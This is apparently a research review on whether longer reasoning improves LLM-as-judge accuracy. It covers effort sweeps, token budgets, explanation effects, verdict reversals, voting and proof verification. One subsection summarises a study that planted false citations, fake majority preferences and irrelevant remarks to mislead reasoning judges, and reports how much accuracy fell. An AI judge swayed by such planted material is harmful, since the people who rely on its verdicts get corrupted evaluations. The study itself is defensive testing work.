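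This is weaker evidence that effort doesn't matter than it appears, because the design left little room for any other result. The judges saw the verified correct answer, and in Laddha and colleagues' experiment, the larger judges did about as well in ten tokens as in thousands when given the correct answer.

The labels are a bigger problem, because most of them came from the judges' own votes. Ten models, three prompts and two effort levels gave 60 verdicts per item, and where at least 90% of them agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct. All 60 agreed on 429 items, so every judge was automatically scored as correct on those at both effort levels, and any mistake they all made would go undetected. On another 124 items, at most one verdict in ten could count as an error.

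The remaining 47 items were ambiguous, and the researchers labeled them by hand. Accuracy on these items was 64.2% at default effort and 64.5% at low effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 6.4 points better at the default and Claude Sonnet 5 did 6.0 points worse, though each gap amounts to eight or nine verdicts out of 141. The result for the ambiguous items is the more informative one, since their labels don't depend on the vote and the judges had plenty of room to improve. However, the set is small, and both effort levels include reasoning.

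On the ambiguous items, 13.5% of verdicts flipped between the two effort levels. But verdicts also change when the same judge is simply run again, so effort may not be the cause.

### Grading against a rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the best controlled of these comparisons, including a check for that kind of random flipping. The three judges were models from their developers' cheaper, faster tiers. They saw one piece of work and one criterion at a time and chose a level, or "met" or "not met". The 5,003 judgments cover nine datasets with human labels, including chemistry answers, medical advice from chatbots, essays by English learners, and dialogue.

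The first runs used each model's default effort. Eight days later, Rao and Callison-Burch repeated them at high effort, with the same items and the answer options in the same order.

| Judge | Reasoning tokens per judgment, default → high | Cost at fixed prices | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 → 178 | 1.25 times | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 596 → 1,775 | 2.08 times | +0.5 (−0.1 to +1.2) |
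| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 789 → 920 | 1.12 times | −0.4 (−1.3 to +0.6) |

DeepSeek's default was already close to high effort, so its row is a weak test. The other two rows are the most precise evidence available that a judge can reason much longer and gain almost nothing. Judging by the upper ends of the intervals, any true average gain is probably at most about one point, even for Gemini, which wrote three times as much.

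Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 comparisons across the three judges and nine sets, and fell in the other 15. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the only statistically significant change was Gemini's gain of 2.5 points on the learners' essays. That brought Gemini to 32.3%, still far below the 51.4% that human raters reached when Rao and Callison-Burch scored each rater against the average of the others. Without the essays, Gemini's overall change turns slightly negative.

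Rao and Callison-Burch also reran about a tenth of the material at default effort to see how much the judges vary on their own. Luna repeated its original verdict on 83.6% of these judgments in the rerun and on 83.7% at high effort, so raising the effort changed its verdicts no more than rerunning it did. Gemini repeated 97.0% of its verdicts in the rerun and 94.0% at high effort. The extra reasoning did change some of Gemini's verdicts, but it made about as many worse as it made better.

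The judges shared many of the remaining errors. On most of the sets with graded levels, all of them gave lower marks than the human raters, even at high effort. Rao and Callison-Burch also examined 84 errors that Jev, a commercial classifier that writes no reasoning, had made with high confidence. The three reasoning judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts at default effort and in 245 of 252 at high effort. Independent errors would have produced about half as many repeats.

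When judges that reason a lot and a classifier that doesn't reason give the same "wrong" mark, the human raters most likely applied the scale in a way the rubric doesn't spell out. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce the low marks, and a judge cannot work out such a convention by thinking longer about one essay.

### Judges that keep gaining

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the widest range of effort levels, with less clear-cut results. It used three OpenAI models at six effort levels to judge recorded sessions of AI agents operating a computer. The judge reads a whole session in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots. For every step, the judge must identify the subgoal the agent was working on and decide whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step advanced or completed it. The 305 tasks have about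 nine subgoals each, and human annotators labelled every step.

The score below is macro-F1, averaged over those four questions. Macro-F1 gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The maximum is 100, and a second human annotator scored 95.4. Output tokens per task are in brackets.

| Effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
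| None | 74.8 (2,069) | 77.2 (1,961) | 71.0 (1,932) |
| Low | 78.4 (2,706) | 75.6 (2,609) | 70.6 (2,309) |
| Medium | 80.1 (3,631) | 76.2 (2,925) | 71.3 (2,942) |
| High | 81.5 (4,900) | 77.1 (4,168) | 72.9 (6,713) |
| Extra high | 82.0 (7,072) | 79.3 (7,192) | 74.5 (11,736) |
| Max | 82.0 (12,004) | 80.9 (18,266) | 75.7 (18,111) |

Sol, the largest of the three models, followed the usual curve, improving quickly and then slowly, and the last 70% increase in tokens added nothing. Terra and Luna were still improving at the maximum. In the last step, Terra gained 1.6 points with two and a half times the tokens, and Luna gained 1.2 points with about one and a half times. A difference of about a point between neighbouring settings could be noise, but both models improved at every step from the low setting upwards.

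Terra's scores show that a short sweep of effort settings can mislead. It scored lower at low and medium effort than with no reasoning at all, and at high effort it only matched its score without reasoning. A researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that reasoning didn't help this judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that too few thinking tokens may cut the explicit reasoning short, while a model with reasoning off relies on its internal computation without disruption. That explanation fits a hard token limit better than an effort setting, which doesn't interrupt the model.

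*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports a similar slow start under real limits. Its benchmark tests choices between fixed options, not judgments of other models' answers. Thoughts of up to 256 tokens did not significantly improve Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy, because the model used them to restate the task. Accuracy rose steadily from 512 to 4,096 tokens.

Sol's flat average also hides opposite changes in its component scores. Between extra high and max, its score for recognizing progress rose by 3.1 points and its feasibility score fell by 3.4. Over the whole range, its score for recognizing completed subgoals rose from 67.8 to 94.3, close to the human 97.6, while its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9. The more Sol reasoned, the less often it called a subgoal infeasible. The rate fell from 9.7% with no reasoning to 5.1% at the maximum, compared with 15.3% for humans. A judge can therefore keep changing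 while its average score stays flat, because gains on one question offset losses on another.

Extra reasoning was fairly cheap here because the judge must read about 145,000 tokens of input per task at any effort setting. Running Sol on the whole benchmark cost $189 with no reasoning and $250 at maximum effort. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort and cost less, at $155 against $199. Zhang and colleagues' smallest judge wrote far more when it reasoned, so moving to a larger model was better value. The choice between a larger judge and more reasoning depends on how much of the total cost comes from reading the input.

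### No sweep on the standard benchmarks

No one appears to have published results for an ordinary reasoning model at a range of effort levels on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues used both benchmarks, but only with reasoning on or off. Performance has been measured across thinking budgets for Reward Reasoning Models, a family of judges trained specifically to reason about verdicts.

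This gap is serious because the flat results above come from tasks where there were particular reasons for extra reasoning to fail. The judges in Grayzel and in Vaugrante and Hagendorff had a reference to compare with. Many of Rao and Callison-Burch's labels depend on how human raters used a scale, and Islam and Song's judges often lacked the deciding frame. On a JudgeBench pair from competition mathematics, by contrast, the judge has everything it needs except a reference, so it may have to solve the problem itself, and the largest gains in on/off comparisons came on such material. A judge of such pairs could plausibly keep improving for as long as a solver would. Hard2Verify, which tests the marking of individual steps in difficult mathematical solutions, found large gains from effort.

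### Where saturation sets in

When a sweep includes a setting with little or no reasoning, the first increase usually brings most of the gain. Flash-Lite gained 7.5 of its total 8.0 points in the first step, and Sol gained 5.3 of its 7.2 by medium effort. Comparisons that start at a model's default setting mostly miss this rise, which is why so many of them find no improvement.

The curve flattens at very different token counts. It flattens at about 1,000 output tokens for Flash-Lite's video comparisons and no later than 2,400 reasoning tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs. Luna was already on the plateau at 100 reasoning tokens per rubric criterion, while Sol needed about 7,000 output tokens for a computer session. Much of the difference reflects how much work each request contains. At extra high effort, Sol wrote about 5,000 more tokens than with reasoning off, or around 550 for each of nine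 subgoals. Per decision, these judges stopped gaining at roughly 100 to 2,000 reasoning tokens. This estimate is crude because neighbouring settings can differ fourfold in tokens, and the curve could flatten anywhere between them.

Effort labels can't replace token counts in such comparisons. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, Google's documentation lists "high" as the default effort level for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet when Grayzel explicitly requested high effort, the model produced four times as many reasoning tokens as it did by default.

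GPT-OSS-120B on proofs, at least from its very low starting point, and Terra and Luna on computer sessions had the most to gain from further effort. All three had room to improve, but so did Flash-Lite, which stayed flat from low effort onwards. Luna is the most useful case because it appears in two of the studies. Going from medium to high effort raised its score by 1.6 points on computer sessions but not at all on rubrics. The token increases weren't identical, but the model was the same, so the task probably accounts for much of the difference. A session record contains hundreds of steps that the judge can check against the screenshots, and a short pass will miss some of them. A rubric judgment involves only one piece of writing and one criterion, and Luna seems to find nothing more after about a hundred tokens.

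## When does longer deliberation make a judge less accurate?

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which models wrote longer reasoning chains for wrong answers than for right ones. The difficulty of the questions could explain both the length and the errors. Suppose a judge writes 500 tokens on each easy comparison and gets 95% right, and writes 3,000 on each hard one and gets 65% right. Its short verdicts are more accurate because those comparisons are easier, and cutting the long ones to 500 tokens might make them worse. Testing whether length also causes errors requires varying it on the same items.

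Reasoning could cause errors in at least three ways. It can narrow the range of scores a judge considers, run on without reaching a conclusion, or replace a correct first verdict with a wrong one.

### Scores that lose their spread

A judge that marks answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every mark, and the software usually keeps only the most likely one. Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B, and a judge that marks them without reasoning has these probabilities:

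| Mark | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 40% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 30% | 10% |
| Average mark | 7.1 | 6.7 |

The answers tie if we compare their most likely marks, which are both 7, but their average marks correctly put A ahead. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes this loss of information as a primary source of inconsistent scores.

Now suppose the judge explains itself before marking, and the explanation adds no information but commits the judge to one mark, chosen with the probabilities in the table. A then gets the higher mark 47% of the time, B does 17% of the time, and they tie 36% of the time. Averaging no longer helps, because after the explanation almost all the probability is on a single mark.

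*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the judgments of four judges with and without a brief explanation first. Explaining first narrowed the spread of marks. With marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench with an explanation → without one. Ties earn half a point.

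| Judge | Marks each answer, most likely mark | Marks each answer, average mark | Names the better answer, average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

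When the judges marked each answer separately, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by a mean of 6.5 points using the average mark, but only 1.4 using the most likely mark. This is consistent with explanations reducing accuracy mainly by removing the spread of probability across marks. That spread also helped distinguish close answers. Without an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely marks tied on 35% of pairs, and its average marks favoured the right answer in 69% of those ties.

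The small judges did need the explanation when they had to name the better answer directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B did no better than chance. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation also made most judges less consistent, but on difficult pairs the consistency of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

Because Wang, Zhang and Choi used the same models and pairs in both conditions, the explanation caused these changes. They didn't vary its length, though, and a brief explanation from an ordinary model may work differently from thousands of tokens of private reasoning. Explaining its marks hurt Llama-3.1-8B most in mathematics and code, where its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 70.2%, while Qwen3-4B gained 19 points in the same category by thinking at length. Perhaps a brief explanation commits the judge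 to a mark before it has worked anything out.

### Reasoning that does not finish

In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between fixed options, such as approving, denying or escalating a request under a policy. Only some of their tasks involve judging another model's work, but the results show what happens when reasoning doesn't end.

The models first give a quick probability for each option. If none reaches 90%, they reason for up to 4,096 tokens and give new probabilities, which count for 75% of the final answer. If the reasoning is unfinished at the limit, the software ends it and reads the probabilities anyway.

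Reinforcement learning rewarded reasoning that improved the probabilities and, in most versions, penalized each token beyond a soft budget. The main test, DecisionPivot, has 7,800 questions, most of them in pairs where the two questions differ in one detail that changes the answer. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both questions right.

| Version of the 4B model | Pair accuracy on DecisionPivot | Average reasoning tokens on a separate test set |
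|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 1,140 |
| Budget of 512 tokens | 52.9% | 511 |
| Budget of 2,048 tokens | 59.2% | 677 |
| Budget of 3,072 tokens | 59.9% | 722 |
| No length penalty | 61.7% | 1,186 |

The version without a length penalty was the most accurate, even though about a third of its traces on DecisionPivot were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth under the 3,072-token budget. Its 1.3-point lead over the model before reinforcement learning could be noise, but the 7.5-point loss under the tightest budget is much too large to be noise. For this model, cutting the reasoning short did more harm than letting it run into the limit.

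The effect of a token budget depended on how much reasoning a question needed. Zhuang and colleagues grouped the questions by how many tokens the 4B model had used on them before reinforcement learning. Under the 2,048-token budget, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. The 3,072-token budget reduced that loss to 4.2 points.

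More seriously, the 9B model's reasoning often fell into repetitive loops. Before reinforcement learning, it failed to finish on 54% of the DecisionPivot questions. Training with the 3,072-token budget raised its accuracy on those questions by 7.3 points and its overall pair accuracy from 53.3% to 59.9%. Some of the 7.3 points may be luck, since a model that looped on a question once might finish on a second try even without training. This doesn't affect the overall gain, which includes every question.

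The training in these experiments changed the rest of the model's behaviour as well as the length of its reasoning. In a separate test on an earlier version, Zhuang and colleagues kept the length penalty but replaced the reward for better probabilities with random noise. Nearly all traces still finished, so the penalty was enough to stop the endless reasoning. This doesn't show that the penalty alone made the 9B model more accurate.

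Unfinished reasoning explains few of the accuracy losses among the stronger small judges in Laddha and colleagues' experiment. Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were all less accurate when they could reason, yet they gave a readable verdict every time. Even Qwen3-0.6B, which was more accurate with reasoning, failed to give a readable verdict in only 4.7% of cases.

### Correct verdicts that turn wrong

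A second look can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. Let q be the accuracy of the quick verdicts, f the share of wrong verdicts that reasoning fixes, and s the share of right verdicts that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × f − q × s

Suppose reasoning corrects 40% of wrong verdicts and reverses 5% of right ones. A judge whose quick verdicts are 60% accurate gains 13 points. A judge that starts at 90% loses half a point, although its reasoning is equally good, because it has few errors to correct and many right verdicts to reverse. Accuracy is therefore most likely to fall on easy items and with strong judges.

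These rates strongly favoured reasoning for the 27B model in *StartLux-Decision*. The model reasoned on 61% of the DecisionPivot questions, where its quick answers were 57% accurate. Its final answers corrected 1,783 errors and introduced 94, so reasoning fixed about 87% of the wrong answers and spoiled between 3% and 4% of the right ones. At those rates, reasoning would lower accuracy only if quick answers were more than about 96% accurate, which is roughly the model's accuracy on the questions it answered without reasoning.

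Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built a judge that makes a similar choice about whether to deliberate. It first picks the better of two answers without deliberating, and the software compares the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. If the chosen verdict is less than about 148 times as probable as the other, the judge writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. Most of the wrong first verdicts had a small margin between the two probabilities, so low confidence was a good indicator of a difficult item.

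| When the judge reflects | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Only when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

A judge that reflected only when unsure was less accurate on all three benchmarks than one that always reflected, so reflection helped on balance even when the judge was already confident. Selective reflection does save tokens.

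Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the verdict after reflection but not the quick one, which could exaggerate the benefit of reflection. However, reflection also raised the accuracy of the original Qwen3-14B by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The researchers describe the gains as consistent across all variants, although their table contains two losses on RewardBench. One is negligible, and the other is a fall from 91.2% to 90.0% in a judge trained by a different method. Both judges were already above 90%, where a loss is most likely according to the formula.

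*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found the same pattern when it changed the length of solvers' reasoning directly. The software added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early, and ended the reasoning at a set budget, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this turning point came earlier on easier problems. The experiment is good evidence that forcing a model to continue causes errors. However, a model that stops on its own may never reach the turning point, and the repeated "Wait" may itself prompt a model to change a correct answer.

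### Pressure and irrelevant details

Judges can also err by reasoning about the wrong things, which Zhang and colleagues suggest explains some of the losses in their comparisons. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, planted misleading material to test whether reasoning models would resist it. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the ordinary Llama 3.3 with a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

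Some of the reasoning traces look like clear examples of overthinking. In one, a false citation led R1 to abandon a correct first judgment about a chemistry question. In another, R1 tried to make sense of the planted remark "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" and chose the wrong answer.

When a false statement said that most people preferred the wrong answer, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart in seven of eight comparisons, across two pairs of models and four sets of preferences. Wang, Lou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such pressure. On one set of human preferences, accuracy fell from 73% to 37% for R1, the reasoning model, and from 70% to 25% for V3, the non-reasoning one. Irrelevant remarks planted in the correct answer lowered accuracy on the same set by 12 points for R1 and 30 points for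 V3.

R1 also favoured whichever answer came last, and more so when a phrase such as "let me think about it" appeared between the answers. V3 favoured the last answer even more strongly on that set, so long private reasoning is unlikely to be the cause.

When judges were shown false authority on factual questions, R1 generally held up at least as well as V3, but the reasoning Llama lost more accuracy than the ordinary one in three of four subjects. In history, its accuracy fell from 61% to 29%, while Llama 3.3's fell from 69% to 52%. Testing each model with and without the planted material shows that the material causes errors. The effect of longer reasoning remains unclear, because the tests didn't vary how long each model reasoned and the paired models also differ in training.

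Laddha and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of length, because they gave judges misleading roles under both of their token limits. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88.2% to 86.9% under the 10-token limit, but from 87.6% to 75.7% under the 8,192-token limit. They suggest that the role has more chances to influence the judge when the reasoning is longer. The spread of accuracy across six roles widened with reasoning in three of the five judges. It narrowed from 10.5 points to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.4 to 0.3 in Qwen3-4B, so more reasoning can also help a judge resist a bad instruction.

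### Grading translations and summaries

The most consistent losses for reasoning models come from grading translations and summaries. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita et al., 2025) evaluated judges by how well their scores correlated with human scores.

| Judge | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.490 | 0.394 | 0.512 | 0.399 |
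| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.441 | 0.351 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.471 | 0.413 | 0.491 | 0.335 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.517 | 0.404 | 0.505 | 0.333 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.577 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 0.337 |

R1 did worse than V3 on two of the three language pairs and on summaries overall. Smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason also did worse than their ordinary counterparts on all three pairs. The main exception was consistency, or whether a summary agrees with its source, where R1 scored 0.565 and V3 scored 0.331. Checking facts against a source gives a judge something definite to verify. Fluency offers less to verify, and R1 fell furthest behind there, scoring 0.157 against V3's 0.356.

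In contrast, raising the reasoning effort of a single model, o3-mini, clearly improved its grading of German and Chinese translations and left its grading of summaries unchanged. R1's deficit therefore can't be a general effect of longer reasoning on translation judges. DeepSeek's reasoning training may have weakened R1's grading in other ways, or R1's particular style of reasoning may suit the task badly. Larionov and colleagues propose stopping R1's reasoning at fixed lengths, which would help to separate these possibilities.

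*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with newer translations. Reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in nearly half of the settings tested. They also reported errors in translations that human experts considered faultless.

Zhan and colleagues then trained reasoning models on 11,960 short examples that imitate how human experts mark errors and add up penalties. The models' reasoning became about 35 times shorter, and the average agreement score rose by 3.9 to 8.7 points, depending on the model. Long reasoning was evidently unnecessary for this task. But the examples also taught the models how severely to mark, and Zhan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better calibrated scores, so the shorter reasoning may have contributed little.

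Both studies also looked at reasoning length without changing it, and neither found that longer traces simply went with worse verdicts. In Zhan and colleagues' data, typical length barely varied with translation difficulty. In Larionov and colleagues' data, o3-mini's longer traces at high effort came with slightly smaller errors in translation scores (a correlation of −0.12). Length was much more closely related to the score itself (−0.47), with longer traces on translations that the judge marked down. A judge that has to list and classify every error will write more about a bad translation, whether or not its verdict is right.

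## Are several short judgments better than one long one?

The effort sweeps used all the extra tokens for one longer chain of reasoning, an approach called sequential scaling. The alternative is parallel scaling, in which a developer runs several independent judgments of the same answers and combines them by majority vote or by averaging the scores.

Several judgments can run in parallel, so five can take little longer than one. Some providers also charge for the prompt only once, so eight scores cost Lail and Markham only five times as much as one. But parallel judgments can't build on one another. If a solution goes wrong at the end of a long calculation, eight attempts that all stop halfway will miss the mistake.

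### What a vote can correct

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of picking the better answer on every pair, and each attempt is independent of the others. A majority of three is right when all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three votes raise accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, and five raise it to 83.7%.

Now suppose another judge gets the same 70 out of 100 pairs right every time. Its accuracy is also 70%, but a thousand votes wouldn't raise it, because every vote repeats the same mistakes.

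Most judges fall somewhere in between. Voting can also make judging less accurate, because it makes the judge's more common verdict on an item more likely to be the final one, whether or not that verdict is right. If the judge picks the better answer in a pair only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three judgments picks it 35% of the time.

Voting over repeated runs of a judge can't raise its accuracy by more than the share of items on which two runs disagree. When the right verdict on an item is the most common one and has probability p, unlimited votes raise accuracy on that item by 1 − p, and two runs disagree at least that often. On other items, voting adds nothing or does harm. Based on Rao and Callison-Burch's reruns of their rubric judges, voting could add at most about 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and probably much less.

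Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far repeated verdicts from one judge share errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that every run makes the same ones. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. With a correlation of r, k votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

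k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between votes is 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes, and if it is 0.7, they are equivalent to 1.3. Consistent with this, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, which is eight more correct pairs with five votes than with one.

Different models share fewer errors, but they still share many. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. A mixed panel also gives weaker judges a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model was more accurate than the panel's majority vote.

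### Eight scores and fewer ties

Lail and Markham report the largest gain from repetition, in an experiment on RewardBench 2. With reasoning switched off, the judge wrote a short explanation and scored each of four answers from 1 to 10. They repeated this up to eight times and chose the answer with the highest average score.

| Judge | 1 score per answer | 2 scores | 3 scores | 5 scores | 8 scores |
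|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

In all three models, taking three scores instead of one brought a little over two-thirds of the gain from taking eight. At the prices Lail and Markham paid, three scores from GPT-5.4 would cost about 2.1 times as much as one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about as much as GPT-5.4, rising from 72.3% with one score to 82.7% with eight.

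However, these figures count every tie for first place as an error, and a judge that scores in whole numbers out of ten often produces ties. The results for GPT-5.4 break down as follows.

| Outcome | One score | Eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer alone in first place | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie for first place | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer alone in first place | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Ties fell by 15.9 points, more than the whole gain in accuracy, so broken ties could explain all of that gain. On balance, 9.8 of those points went to the right answer and 6.1 to a wrong one. The judge with eight scores picked a wrong answer outright almost twice as often as the judge with one.

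Tossing a coin would also have broken the ties. If every tie was between the right answer and one wrong answer, a coin would raise the single score from 71.7% to 81.9% and the average of eight from 81.5% to 83.8%, so averaging would add only about 1.9 points. If all four answers tied each time, averaging would add 5.8 points, and it would add more if many ties were between wrong answers only. The averages therefore carried some information about which answer was better, but less than the 9.8-point gain suggests. RewardBench 2's own rules give partial credit for ties that include the right answer, and would probably show a smaller gain.

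Averaging works partly because the scores vary randomly. Lail and Markham tested different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies between runs. A single score was about equally accurate at every temperature, but averaging eight raised accuracy by 4.6 points at a temperature of 0 and by 9.8 at 1. Scores that vary between 7 and 8 produce a finer average than scores that are nearly always 7. The spread of probabilities had a similar effect for judges that gave no explanation.

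Verdicts on pairs leave less room for this effect, and repeating them has helped much less. Jayarao and colleagues combined three quick verdicts from each of their Qwen3 judges on the original RewardBench. This raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the model, while thinking raised it by 10 to 11. In the Reasoning category, where the 4B model gained the most from thinking, the extra verdicts added only 0.7 points.

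The three verdicts also used more computation than thinking did, 3 times the baseline compared with 1.8 times. That comparison is a little unfair to voting because it counts reading the prompt three times. Reading accounts for about four-fifths of the computation in a quick judgment, so three verdicts that shared one reading would use about 1.4 times the baseline. Five would use as much as thinking, but the two extra votes would be unlikely to close a gap of almost ten points.

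Lail and Markham describe their gains as "noise control, not new judgment". They add that reasoning may also reduce the noise and so replace averaging, but they ran no experiments with reasoning turned on.

### Marking the steps of a proof

Longer reasoning has a much clearer advantage on a harder task. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked judges to mark every step of 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and found 58% of them correct. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong, and the judges had no reference solution.

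Pandit and colleagues score the judges by balanced F1. If a is the share of correct steps that the judge passes and b is the share of faulty steps that it catches, then

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Balanced F1 is an average of the share of correct steps a judge passes and the share of faulty steps it catches. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. GPT-4.1 passed 98.2% of the correct steps and caught 14.1% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average is 56.2, but the balanced F1 is 24.7.

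Increasing the reasoning effort from low to high raised gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.69 to 70.93 and gpt-oss-120B's from 61.46 to 74.64. GPT-5's score rose from about 76 to 86, a relative gain of 12.3%. These are among the largest gains from effort in any test of judges, and the judges had to follow the mathematics without help.

To test voting, Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B mark each solution 32 times at low effort. They then drew between 4 and 16 of these markings at random and took a majority vote on each step. The score barely changed, and a majority vote of sixteen low-effort markings still scored well below a single high-effort judgment.

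Their explanation is that the judge has to mark the steps in order, so more time on each step helps more than several rushed passes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for solving, in a test where a Gemma 3 model had to carry out long sequences of simple operations. Majority voting helped slightly, but much less than spending the same number of tokens on written reasoning.

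The voting rule could also be responsible, because judges on this benchmark err mostly by passing faulty steps. Even at high effort, gpt-oss-20B passed 93% of the correct steps but caught only 57% of the faulty ones. If a quick check detects a certain flaw 30% of the time, a majority of five such checks will detect it only 16% of the time. If one detection is enough to reject the step, five checks will catch the flaw 83% of the time.

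*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested that stricter rule on 300 human-graded olympiad proofs. Majority voting again changed almost nothing. Rejecting a proof whenever any check found a flaw worked much better. A more efficient version checked the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, stopping at the first flaw. The table gives balanced F1, with tokens per proof in brackets. The token counts include input tokens, weighted by their lower price.

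| Judge | One check | Any of 12 checks objects | Whole proof, then its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78 (2,976) | 87 (35,676) | 85 (7,147) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52 (3,089) | 77 (40,667) | 79 (11,680) |

For GPT-5-mini, both methods also gained more per token than longer reasoning did, which weakens the argument that checking proofs has to be sequential. The repeated checks found different flaws, but majority voting discarded most of that information. However, Huang and colleagues asked for a verdict on the whole proof, which is easier to get right than a mark for every step.

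Some of the improvement from repeated judging may come from stricter judgments, which a developer can also get by changing the prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with different prompts for judging competition proofs. With one prompt, only 23% of the proofs the model accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% were correct, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

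A rule that rejects a proof on a single objection also depends on the quality of the objections. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had passed. In ten cases the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed, and its objection was nonsense in only four. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The rule raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score considerably, but anyone using that model's objections to correct proofs would spend much of the time looking for flaws that don't exist.

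### Voting on top of thinking

Long and repeated judgments can also work together. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had judges rank about seven responses to each of 842 instructions by how well they followed it. The judge either decided whether each response met each requirement (the checklist format) or compared the responses two at a time (the pairwise format). The score is a rank correlation with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People scored 0.755 in the checklist format.

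| Setting | Qwen3-32B, checklist | Qwen3-32B, pairs | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Thinking on, one judgment | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Thinking on, 3 votes | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
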